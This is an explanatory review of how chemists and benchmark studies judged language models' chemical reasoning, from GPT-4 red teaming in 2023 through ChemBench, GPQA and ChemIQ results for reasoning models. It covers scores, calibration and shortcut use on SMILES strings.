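# How Assessments of Language Models' Chemical Reasoning Changed from GPT-4 to Reasoning Models

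## What expert testers said about GPT-4's chemistry in 2023

A language model is a computer program that computes what text is likely to follow a given text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a March 2023 document on the model's abilities and risks, describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. It is then trained further to make the kinds of outputs that human raters prefer more likely. GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry comes mostly from the chemical writing in its training text, since neither stage teaches chemistry as a subject.

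Chemists have two common ways to write a molecule as text. The IUPAC name, which follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, describes the structure in words, so someone who knows the rules can draw the molecule from its name. SMILES writes the molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol, for instance, is CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen. The string omits the hydrogen atoms because the rules of bonding determine how many there are. OCC is an equally valid string for the same molecule.

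GPT-4 starts answering at once and has no built-in step for going back over mistakes. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long series of intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its system card for o1, an early reasoning model, that this training teaches a model to try different strategies and recognize its errors. The chemists Hocky and White (2025), in *Looking back and to the future*, judged that reasoning models address many of the criticisms of language models, such as being bad at mathematics and logic puzzles. In 2023 there were also several criticisms from chemistry, which reasoning models may or may not address.

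"Knowing chemistry" can mean at least three things. A model may recall facts, such as what a reagent is normally used for. It may be able to work on an unfamiliar structure by counting the atoms, naming the molecule or predicting its reactions. Or it may be reliable enough for a chemist to use, which also depends on how easily the chemist can spot its mistakes. A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. GPT-4, for example, could explain a good deal of textbook chemistry and still miscount the carbon atoms in a short SMILES string.

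### OpenAI's red teaming

Some of the earliest expert judgements of GPT-4 came from red teaming, in which experts try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. Chemistry was one of thirteen fields on its list, so probably few of them were chemists. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* and reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on testing over several months.

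The expert testing was qualitative. Testers started with a guess about where the risks were highest, probed there, and adjusted their approach as they learned more and as OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI published no common set of chemistry questions and no score, and wrote that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. Most of the chemistry findings it reported are in a section on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, often without separating the four. The GPT-4 system card is therefore good evidence that the model could do certain things and go wrong in certain ways, but it gives little indication of how often.

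Testers put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and finished their research sooner with GPT-4. In some cases they saved several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI saw a key risk in the model's recall and explanation, because it could gather public but hard-to-find information and put it in terms a non-expert could follow. OpenAI did not report how many questions the testers asked or how often they saved hours. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do …* (Gaulkin, 2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods.

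The same testers often found the output too vague to use, impractical or factually wrong. Longer responses were more likely to contain inaccuracies, and requests for multi-step instructions were more likely to produce vague or mistaken answers. The errors were not obvious, since inaccurate answers often read persuasively. OpenAI warned more generally that such errors can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who see it answer correctly on familiar topics start to trust it on unfamiliar ones.

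Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who spent about ten hours with the model, was not persuaded by its answers. Kahn told Gaulkin that their detailed, procedural form was "a little bit novel" but no cause for alarm. Kahn's field is military security, so a chemist might have judged the chemical answers differently.

### Andrew White's account

Andrew White, then an associate professor of chemical engineering, gave the best-known account of any chemist among the testers. He had used early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, according to the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era* (2023). He told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new harmful compound. He did this with plug-ins that gave the model access to outside sources such as scientific papers.

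In one sentence of the system card that seems to contradict him, OpenAI wrote that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances.

The two statements conflict less than they first appear to. Suggesting a compound only requires writing down a structure, and Murgia reported no laboratory test of whether this one could be made or would behave as expected. OpenAI did not define "engineer", which may well mean more than proposing a structure. The plug-ins also add abilities that GPT-4 lacks. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described testers who combined GPT-4 with other tools for a chemistry task, so its claim about new substances may cover only the model by itself. None of the testing experts Gaulkin contacted would give details of their tests, and outsiders cannot settle the remaining disagreement.

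In *The Role of GPT-4 in Drug Discovery*, an article for a drug-trial company, White asked how much chemistry GPT-4 had done in one example where it used tools, and answered "Not much". It had mostly reasoned about the task, selected tools and identified compound names. He was still optimistic, telling Murgia that GPT-4 would equip everyone "to do chemistry faster and more accurately", though he also saw a significant risk of dangerous use. In Chemistry World's *Five ways that chemists can use GPT-4 and other generative AI tools*, he made a more modest prediction that GPT-4 would give chemists who used it "small advantages" and would not replace any chemists.

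### The first systematic tests

Red teaming left open how often the models were right. Two research groups published numbers in 2023, and one of them was White's own.

In *Assessment of chemistry knowledge in large language models that generate code*, White, Hocky and colleagues (2023) tested the models that came before GPT-4. They wrote 84 problems in ten topics, each an unfinished Python function for the model to complete. For most problems, a program ran the code and checked what it returned, but about two dozen, such as those that required a plot, needed a human judge.

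The best model solved 75% of the problems. Its scores ranged from 100% in quantum mechanics to 40% in spectroscopy, with only around ten problems in each topic. Prompt wording changed some models' scores by about 30 percentage points, and even a copyright notice at the top of a file could raise the score. The group also tested two models without code, asking them to name 100 random molecules from PubChem, a public database, from SMILES strings of fewer than 60 characters. Neither model named any of the molecules correctly.

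Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, tested GPT-4 and four other models on eight tasks, ranging from naming molecules to predicting reactions, which they chose with chemists at the University of Notre Dame. They ran each model on 100 test items per task, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and repeated every run five times. GPT-4 had the best average rank of the five models, but its performance depended heavily on the task. The table shows its best accuracy on naming and on yield prediction, which only required deciding whether a reaction's yield would be high. The table also shows results from purpose-built programs where the paper provides them.

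| Task | GPT-4 | Specialized program |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 0% | 55% |
| IUPAC name to SMILES | 1.4% | 70% |
| SMILES to molecular formula | 8.6% | none |
| IUPAC name to molecular formula | 11.8% | none |
| High or low yield, first reaction dataset | 80% | 96% |
| High or low yield, second reaction dataset | 76% | 96% |

GPT-4 fell about 70 percentage points behind a specialized program when it had to write out the product of a reaction. It did far better when it could choose between options or describe a molecule in prose. Guo and colleagues traced much of the weakness to SMILES. A model has to infer the hydrogen atoms that a SMILES string omits and recognize when different strings represent the same molecule. Software also splits the string, before the model processes it, into pieces that may not match chemical units. In one of their examples, GPT-4 gave a molecule with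 eight carbon atoms a formula with nine.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from these figures. The specialized programs had trained on thousands of examples of the same task, while GPT-4 saw 20 at most. The standard prompt also told GPT-4 to return only the answer, so it could not write down intermediate steps such as a count of the atoms. A chemist naming a complicated molecule without pencil and paper would also do worse, though perhaps would still get some right. Guo and colleagues proposed trying chain-of-thought prompting next, and Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) later found in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* that language models could convert SMILES strings to IUPAC names.

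### Giving the model chemistry software

GPT-4 was good at understanding requests in plain English, so some researchers connected it to existing programs that convert chemical names, search databases and predict reactions. They did this rather than wait for better models.

Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, describe ChemCrow, a system that gives GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. White helped develop it, and a first version appeared in 2023. The team reasoned that GPT-4 could not consistently multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or turn an IUPAC name into a structure, whereas a calculator and a name converter give exact answers. In ChemCrow, GPT-4 writes a thought about the task, names a tool and its input, and stops. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. GPT-4 then continues, calling more tools if necessary, until it reaches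 a final answer.

ChemCrow, connected to a robotic laboratory, planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Bran and colleagues conceded that a person with the same tools could probably have achieved the same result. They also had four expert chemists compare ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks. The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow for the correctness of its chemistry and how fully it completed the tasks, but rated the quality of reasoning about the same, as one would expect since GPT-4 did the reasoning in both.

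*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) presents Coscientist, a similar system with more emphasis on running experiments. Gabe Gomes, whose team built it, told Chemistry World that Coscientist designs experiments to suit the available hardware, carries them out and analyses the results. Such systems can be very useful to a laboratory, but their results are hard to interpret as evidence about the language model, because a correct structure may come entirely from the software tools. Later researchers had to test the models without tools to find out whether the models themselves had improved.

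### Four criticisms

The work of 2023 left four criticisms that later tests could check.

The broadest criticism was that language models recall when they should reason. White and colleagues stated that the models were incapable of reasoning, and their examples partly support this. When they asked for a "highly accurate" quantum calculation, the model frequently picked a relativistic method whatever the property in question, apparently because it had memorized an association between the words "accurate" and "relativistic". It also failed every time on an unusual variant of a common problem about two vibrating atoms. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness when Guo and colleagues asked it whether molecules block HIV replication. It was right 99% of the time, but only 63% once they removed wording from the prompt that was tied to the answer.

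This weakness can be harder to see in tests that use common molecules. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes a 2023 test by Castro Nascimento and Pimentel in which ChatGPT, running an older model than GPT-4, converted between names and SMILES correctly about 27% of the time, far above GPT-4's results in the table. The choice of molecules probably explains much of the gap, since the name and SMILES string of a common compound appear together in many documents.

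A narrower complaint was that the models could not read molecular structures. The notation might have been at fault, since even a good chemist who had never learned SMILES could not read it. When Guo and colleagues tried SELFIES, an alternative notation designed to make invalid molecules less likely, results got worse on all four tasks where they used it. They suspected that the models had seen less SELFIES in training. The failure was therefore partly due to unfamiliar notation, and the 2023 tests could not measure how well the models understood structure apart from that.

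Critics also objected that GPT-4 stated errors confidently. The system card reports testers' impressions of this, and the ChemCrow study provides more controlled evidence. Bran and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same pairs of answers that chemists had judged. It preferred plain GPT-4's answers, typically because they were fluent and looked complete, but the chemists had found those answers factually wrong. Readers who don't know the subject are in much the same position as the GPT-4 grader, and the criticism matters most for them because they would rely on the model most.

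Finally, multi-step answers were unreliable, partly because the chance of an error grows with each step. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets every step of a ten-step answer right only about 35% of the time. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes could do much better, so training in self-correction should be most likely to help with these answers. But the 2023 evidence on multi-step answers was limited, consisting mostly of the testers' observation that longer responses contained more inaccuracies. Neither Guo and colleagues nor White and colleagues graded the separate steps of an answer.

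OpenAI's later assessments put chemistry in a single category with biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated both o1 and its predecessor, o1-preview, as medium risk in this category, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Medium was the highest rating at which the company's rules allowed it to release a model. The rating concerns help with serious harm, so a chemist cannot use it to judge how far to trust an answer. OpenAI also said in the o1 system card that its tests for hallucination, the invention of false information, did not cover chemistry.

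## Exam-style questions: ChemBench and the chemistry part of GPQA

The 2023 tests mostly compared GPT-4 with other programs and gave little idea of how a chemist would score on the same questions. Two benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions for comparing models, came with human scores. ChemBench covers only chemistry, while GPQA also includes physics and biology. Researchers have run both benchmarks on reasoning and non-reasoning models, which helps show what reasoning training changed.

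### How ChemBench works

ChemBench comes from the group of Kevin Jablonka, a chemist at Friedrich Schiller University Jena. He wrote in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that he wanted to know how good the models he was training were at chemistry, but found no benchmark that suited him. His group collected and reviewed questions daily. They then needed chemists to take the test, because nobody could say whether a score of 20%, 50% or 80% was impressive.

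The full ChemBench set has 2,788 questions, of which 2,544 are multiple choice. According to *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, a summary of the published study, the team produced 1,039 of the questions by hand, drawing on university exams, chemistry olympiads and textbooks. They generated the other 1,749 semi-automatically from chemical databases, with questions about topics such as hazard labels and oxidation states. A partly correct answer counts as wrong.

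Nineteen chemists, most of them PhD students, answered a varied subset of 236 questions. For some of these they could use web search and chemical drawing software, but not language models. The group's website also showed them drawings of the molecules, since most chemists don't find SMILES intuitive, while the models had to work from the SMILES strings.

The first version of the study, from April 2024, predates o1. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported that models were already ahead of chemists on every topic. The published version of May 2025 includes o1-preview, which scored nearly twice as high as the best chemist on the subset. Reasoning training therefore didn't first put models ahead, though it may have widened their lead.

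Yet o1-preview correctly predicted the number of signals in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum only 22% of the time, although many chemists learn to do this as students. Atoms in equivalent positions share a signal, so the task is mostly to spot symmetry. Diethyl ether, CCOCC in SMILES, has ten hydrogen atoms but only two hydrogen signals, because its two halves mirror each other. Symmetry is usually easy to see in a drawing, but equivalent atoms can be far apart in the SMILES string for a molecule with several rings. The notation may therefore cause some of the difficulty.

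The models also did worse on the database questions than on the textbook-style ones. When the team asked them which of two molecules a chemist would prefer in early drug screening, their choices were often no better than random, although chemists agreed with one another reasonably well. The models' scores did not depend on how complex a molecule was. A model that worked through each structure atom by atom should do worse on large molecules, so this result suggests that the models may have relied on similarity to their training text. It supports the 2023 criticism that language models rely on recall for questions that require reasoning.

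### What "better than chemists" means

Chemists specialize, and ChemBench has questions from many branches, including organic, inorganic, physical, analytical and technical chemistry. Suppose there were five equal branches, and each chemist answered 80% of the questions correctly in her own branch and 30% in each of the others. Her total would be 40%. A model that got 75% in every branch would score nearly twice as high overall, but lower than each chemist in her own branch. o1-preview's lead is therefore compatible with specialists knowing more in their own branches.

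Questions on rules and regulations also widen the gap between the models and the chemists. GPT-4 scored 71% on questions from a German certification exam on the sale of dangerous chemicals, while the chemists scored 3% on the part of it they took. Few research chemists have a reason to memorize this material, and one who needed it would look it up. The models' breadth is still useful, particularly to a student or a small company with no specialist to ask, but it doesn't help a specialist decide whether to trust a model over her own judgement.

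### Stated confidence

The ChemBench team also asked several of the best models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For most models, the ratings had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were right. On safety questions, GPT-4 rated its confidence 1 on a question it answered correctly and 4 on six it got wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better overall, but on hazard pictograms its ratings averaged 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones, a difference too small for a user to act on.

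The chemists hesitated more than the models and sometimes admitted that they weren't sure. Jablonka told Körner, in the University of Jena article *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, that this contrast was particularly noticeable on questions about interpreting structures, such as predicting NMR spectra. He warned that confident wrong answers could cause problems in sensitive areas of research.

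GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are non-reasoning models. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of experiments, gives some reason to doubt that reasoning training fixed the problem. Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, answered about 28% of the chemistry questions correctly and rated its confidence at about 4.4 out of 5 on average. Predicting experiments is much harder than answering exam questions, and the average doesn't show whether the model was more confident when it was right. But a chemist who took its ratings at face value would have trusted far too many of its answers.

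### o1 and the GPQA scores

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023, after paying PhD-level contractors to write questions that people outside the field could not answer by searching the web. AI companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest questions, each with four options. Noel O'Boyle, who works on chemistry software, called it the gold standard for measuring reasoning in *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026).

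OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and announced results for the full o1 the same day. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports scores by subject for both models and for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt. The last column shows how much lower o1's error rate is than GPT-4o's, as a share of GPT-4o's error rate.

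| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 41% |
| Physics | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 82% |
| Biology | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 20% |
| All | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 54% |

The error rate fell by a much larger proportion in physics than in chemistry, as the last column shows, although the gains in points were fairly similar (33.3 and 24.5). o1 came close to solving the physics questions, getting 7.2% wrong compared with GPT-4o's 40.5%, but it still got 35.3% of the chemistry questions wrong, down from 59.8%.

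Guessing inflates all of these scores, since a model that picked options at random would get 25%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share of answers it knows is its score minus 25, divided by 75. In chemistry this gives about 20% for GPT-4o and 53% for o1. The formula is crude and overestimates what a model knows if the model can rule out one or two options and so guess better than chance. It still suggests that o1 could solve more than twice as many of the chemistry questions as GPT-4o, but was unable to solve nearly half of them.

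The gap between subjects also appeared in other companies' models. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models from four companies, and all did more than 25% better in physics than in chemistry or biology. The models also wrote longer chains of thought on the chemistry questions, without getting more of them right. Balachandran and colleagues suggested that many physics questions break down into several simple mathematical steps, while chemistry questions may depend more on knowledge or on steps specific to the field, such as working out what happens in a reaction.

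OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions, and o1 outscored them. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Whether o1 outscores experts also depends on which human score is used. It beat the widely quoted 69.7% that O'Boyle cites for PhD-level scientists, but not the 81.3% that Balachandran and colleagues give for experts on the Diamond set. The higher figure may overstate the experts' ability, because their agreement on the answers helped to decide which questions went into the set.

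### Errors that voting did not fix

OpenAI also had each model answer every question 64 times and scored the most common answer. In chemistry, this raised o1's score only from 64.7% to 65.6%. Balachandran and colleagues count 93 chemistry questions in the Diamond set, so the gain was less than one question.

Voting is good at removing scattered errors, but it can't help when a model keeps choosing the same wrong option. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three options, the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 answers. GPT-4o's physics score rose from 59.5% to 68.6% with voting, perhaps because many of its errors were slips in calculation. The result for o1 in chemistry suggests more consistent errors, such as a missing fact or a wrong idea about how a reaction proceeds. Some of its errors may still have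 been slips, since voting also discards right answers that the model gives only occasionally, and this can offset the gain from correcting slips.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives direct evidence of stable errors on a few GPQA questions, where weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. The analysis flagged only six of 165 Diamond questions, though, while o1 still got 32 chemistry questions wrong after voting. A mistake in the answer key could also produce this pattern, and the analysis assumed that the key was correct.

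Balachandran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o five tries at each question and counted it as solved if any try was right. GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average on a single try. They inferred that a non-reasoning model is highly likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's. However, each question has four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The best reasoning models averaged between 76% and 78%, so GPT-4o could have come this close by guessing.

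### Scores after o1

The overall score kept rising. OpenAI reported 83.3% for o3, the successor to o1, without tools. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the top score is 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Companies have an interest in reporting high scores, but the research group Epoch AI compared eight company-reported scores with results from its own runs and found no significant differences. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%.

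These totals combine the three subjects, and scores for chemistry alone are much harder to find after o1. *Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that a system with web search and code tools scored 53.1% in chemistry and 75.2% in physics. The system was tested on the larger GPQA Extended set, so its chemistry score cannot be compared with o1's, but chemistry was again the weakest subject.

The total score sets a lower limit on the chemistry score. GPT-6 Astra got 3.7% of the 198 questions wrong, or about 7.3 on average. If all of these were among the 93 chemistry questions, it would still have answered 85.7 of them (92%) correctly, so it must have gotten right most of the chemistry questions that o1 got wrong. For o3, the same calculation gives a minimum of 64%, so its total alone doesn't prove that it was better than o1 at chemistry.

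Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the benchmark "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Vals AI (*GPQA Diamond*) has stopped running it on new models for the same reason. With only about seven questions still answered incorrectly, a few ambiguous or faulty ones could account for much of the remaining error.

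Reasoning training probably does not explain the whole rise in scores from GPT-4o to later models. In figures that O'Boyle took mainly from Epoch AI, GPT-4o scored 49%, o1 scored 76%, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from April 2025, scored 67%. A model without reasoning training therefore covered two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and o1. However, GPT-4.1 came out after o1, and OpenAI may have trained it on text from reasoning models, which would make the effect of reasoning training hard to separate from that of other improvements. GPT-4.1 could also write out intermediate steps without being specially trained to.

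### Does GPQA test knowledge or reasoning?

Some critics object that GPQA measures specialist knowledge and that companies are wrong to present it as a test of reasoning. When Rein and colleagues built GPQA, skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% even with web access, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This gives the objection some support, because these people could presumably reason well but lacked expertise. In *FrontierScience*, a benchmark paper from OpenAI itself, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise judged that tests such as GPQA largely target knowledge retrieval or the recognition of well-known concepts.

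But expertise includes practised ways of solving problems as well as facts, so the outsiders' low score can't settle the matter. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by experiment. They trained copies of two small non-reasoning models, Qwen and Llama, to imitate the chains of thought of DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model. They also extracted general facts from R1's chains of thought on each GPQA question, removed anything specific to the question, and put these facts in the prompt.

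| GPQA score (%) | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3 | 28.1 |
| With reasoning training | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| With R1's facts | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| With both | 54.5 | 54.7 |

The facts helped more than the training did, which supports the objection. But the facts came from a model that had already worked on the question, so the small models didn't have to work out which facts were relevant, which is a good part of solving a chemistry problem. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the small models might already have learned some of the facts and failed to retrieve them.

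A further experiment suggests that this was often the case. Copies trained only on mathematics also improved on GPQA, Qwen to 39.5% and Llama to 36.2%. When Li and colleagues tested these copies on the facts they had used, they got about as many right as the original models. Yet on a similar benchmark, the original models' scores rose more when they were given facts from the mathematics-trained copies' chains of thought than when they were given facts from their own. The training had apparently made the models better at recalling facts they had already learned.

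If large models behave in the same way, a higher GPQA score can reflect better reasoning even when the question depends on a fact. They may not, because the models tested were small and learned by imitation, without the reinforcement learning used to train o1. Li and colleagues also did not separate out chemistry. The objection is strongest against treating the score as a measure of reasoning alone. It is also consistent with the slower progress in chemistry, since Li and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets helped more on questions that involved mathematics.

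Newly written problems are another way to test models, because a model can't have memorized their answers. Wang and colleagues had olympiad medallists and coaches write original short-answer questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 77% overall. Models did better in chemistry than in the other two subjects, so chemistry is not always the weak subject for reasoning models. But the writers threw out questions that OpenAI's models could already answer, which makes it hard to compare the subjects' difficulty.

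### What Jablonka and O'Boyle concluded

In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, Jablonka called the leading models "literally 'superhuman'" on these chemistry tests. He wrote that he would try hard to recruit a student who did twice as well as the others in exams, and that perhaps chemists should be as eager to bring the models into their research. He also thought that teachers should reconsider what their exams are for if a model can pass them so easily. These two conclusions are in slight tension, because doing best in an exam is a weaker reason to recruit someone if the exam measures less of what a chemist needs. He described AI to Körner as a tool that supports chemists and does not replace them.

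O'Boyle rejected the word "superhuman" for GPQA. He argued that a biologist has no reason to do well on the physics questions, and that a model would be impressive if it beat experts in their own area. From the 69.7% figure, he estimated that a scientist would score about 55% outside their own field, assuming a perfect score within it. Rein and colleagues found lower scores for both, 65% for experts in their own field and 34% for outsiders, though on a broader set of questions than Diamond. Recent models also exceed the 81.3% that experts scored on Diamond itself, so they seem to have met O'Boyle's condition, at least on multiple-choice questions. He is right that GPQA can't show much more, since he would expect three experts, one from each field, to answer every question correctly together.

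His practical advice was more favourable to the models. He wrote that scientists who tried ChatGPT when it first came out and found it of little use for reasoning should try again, and that a recent model had worked "exceptionally well" on one of his own tasks.

Jablonka has since become more critical of scores that count only final answers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, covers more than 25,000 runs in which models used tools to carry out scientific tasks, including chemical analysis. In 68% of the runs, the model gathered evidence but did not use it. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution, because the steps were labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models. Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that evaluations based on outcomes cannot detect such failures. A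 model that ignores evidence can still choose the right option out of four, and it would lose no marks for this on ChemBench or GPQA.

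## Controlled tests of whether models can read molecular structures

Questions in ChemBench and GPQA often test both chemical knowledge and the ability to read a molecular structure. A model may answer incorrectly because it lacks a fact or misreads a SMILES string, and it can find the correct answer by ruling out the other options. Several groups have since built tests that require less chemical knowledge and have no answer options, so the model has to work out its answer from the structure.

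### How ChemIQ works

Runcie and colleagues at the University of Oxford built the ChemIQ benchmark. Its July 2025 version has 816 questions, which a program generated mostly from a database of drug-like molecules. The models answered without chemistry software.

Every question requires a short answer, such as a number, a name or a SMILES string, so guessing rarely works. In the atom-mapping task, for example, the model gets two SMILES strings for the same molecule and must match each atom in one with the same atom in the other. Ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, and the first atom of CCO is the third atom of OCC. A molecule with ten atoms has about 3.6 million possible mappings, and only one is correct.

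Memorization is also unlikely to help much. A model may have seen some of the molecules in its training text, perhaps with their names, but probably not the number of bonds between two randomly chosen points. If the questions leak into training data, the team can generate new ones.

The shortest-path task uses those random points. The program attaches two markers, written as asterisks, to a molecule, and the model must count the bonds on the shortest route between them. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, shows why this can be difficult. Its SMILES string is C1CCCCC1, where the two 1s mark the bond between the first and last atoms that closes the ring. These atoms are at opposite ends of the string but are neighbours in the molecule. With a marker on each, the string becomes `*C1CCCCC1*`. Counting along the string gives seven bonds, but the correct answer is three: one from the first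 marker to its carbon, one between the two carbons, and one to the second marker.

### Scores at different reasoning budgets

Three non-reasoning models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, scored between 3% and 7%. The reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 scored between 50% and 57% at their highest settings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's models on five tasks.

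| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low | o3-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting carbon atoms | 4 | 70 | 92 |
| Shortest path | 11 | 41 | 89 |
| Atom mapping | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 0 | 10 | 29 |
| Reaction product | 18 | 36 | 56 |

(The paper's text gives 52% for o3-mini's atom mapping, slightly more than the 50% in its full results.)

The gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the two models may differ in size and training data. The prompts also told the models to write only the answer. On the shortest-path questions, GPT-4o wrote an average of two tokens (the short pieces into which software splits text), while o3-mini on its high setting produced about 10,000. Like GPT-4 in the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o might have done better if allowed to write out its steps.

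Running one model at several reasoning budgets avoids most of these problems, since the model knows the same chemistry at every setting. o3-mini's overall score rose from 27% at low reasoning effort to 43% at medium and 57% at high. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 3% without reasoning to 35% with the largest budget. These gains must come from the extra intermediate steps. They don't show how much the reasoning training contributed, because a model that has learned to reason at length may do unusually badly when it has to stop early.

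Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off at about 55% over its three largest token budgets. But it wrote only about 13,000 tokens per question even when allowed more than 32,000, so we can't tell whether longer reasoning would have helped.

The naming result differs most clearly from those of 2023, when GPT-4 and earlier models scored zero or close to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 44%. Runcie and colleagues graded more leniently than most earlier researchers, accepting any name that a program could convert back into the right molecule. The lenient grading can't explain the improvement, since GPT-4o still failed on all 100 molecules.

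o3-mini's naming errors depended on the kind of molecule. When the team attached three halogen atoms to benzene, a single ring, it named all 20 molecules correctly on its high setting. It managed only 8 of 20 for naphthalene, in which two rings share a bond. The rules for numbering the atoms of such fused rings are more complicated, so the model may have read some of these structures correctly and then numbered them wrongly.

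The reaction questions used nine reactions that undergraduates learn, so 56% is a weak result by a chemist's standards, though three times GPT-4o's score.

### Working out structures from NMR spectra

The hardest task was NMR structure elucidation, which means working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectra. Each prompt contained the molecular formula and a list of signals from simulated spectra. For molecules with up to ten atoms, not counting hydrogen, the reasoning models found the right structure 73% to 94% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for the non-reasoning models.

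This is surprising because o1-preview rarely predicted the number of signals correctly in ChemBench. However, the two results come from different models, and a small molecule's formula and signals together rule out most candidate structures. Simulated spectra also lack the noise and impurity signals found in real ones.

The models did much worse on drug-sized molecules of up to 30 atoms, even though the prompts included two-dimensional spectra, which help show how the atoms connect. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 of 50, including one with 25 atoms. o3-mini solved three and DeepSeek R1 solved two. o3-mini returned no answer to nine of the questions, perhaps because it reached its output limit.

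Newer models do better at this kind of problem. On *MolQuest* (2026), another structure-elucidation benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash solved 52% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 48%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 20% and 30%.

### What happened with randomized SMILES

The main evidence against the models' understanding of structure comes from the same study. Chemistry programs can assign each molecule a standard string, its canonical SMILES. A randomized SMILES string lists the same atoms in a different order. A model that works out the whole structure should score about the same on either string. The table shows how scores changed from canonical to randomized strings, with each model at its highest setting.

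| Task | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 89 → 56 | 72 → 54 | 67 → 52 |
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 29 → 28 | 44 → 33 | 30 → 10 |
| Reaction product | 56 → 64 | 62 → 49 | 53 → 38 |

o3-mini's shortest-path score fell by 33 points, or roughly 40% of its original value. Runcie and colleagues took this as a sign that the models may use shortcuts and not work out the full structure. One shortcut was easy to identify. The canonical strings in this task always began with a marker, so a model could often infer the distance from the position of the second one. In `*CCCC*`, a chain of four carbon atoms, counting along the string gives the correct answer of five bonds. The same molecule can also be written `C(C*)CC*`, where the parentheses enclose a branch. Now only two carbon atoms stand between the markers in the string, and the shortcut gives three bonds.

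But the fall doesn't mean that o3-mini was only using the shortcut. On the randomized strings, GPT-4o scored about 6%, the same as random guessing, while o3-mini scored ten times as much. o3-mini also wrote about 50% more text on these questions, as one would expect if they took more work. A chemist reading by hand would probably make more mistakes on randomized strings too.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. o3-mini's naming score hardly changed, and its reaction score rose by only four questions out of 45. But its accuracy at naming benzene rings with six different chemical groups attached fell from 83% to 30%. This task has no markers, so the position shortcut can't be the cause. The model may have recognized the groups partly by how canonical SMILES usually writes them.

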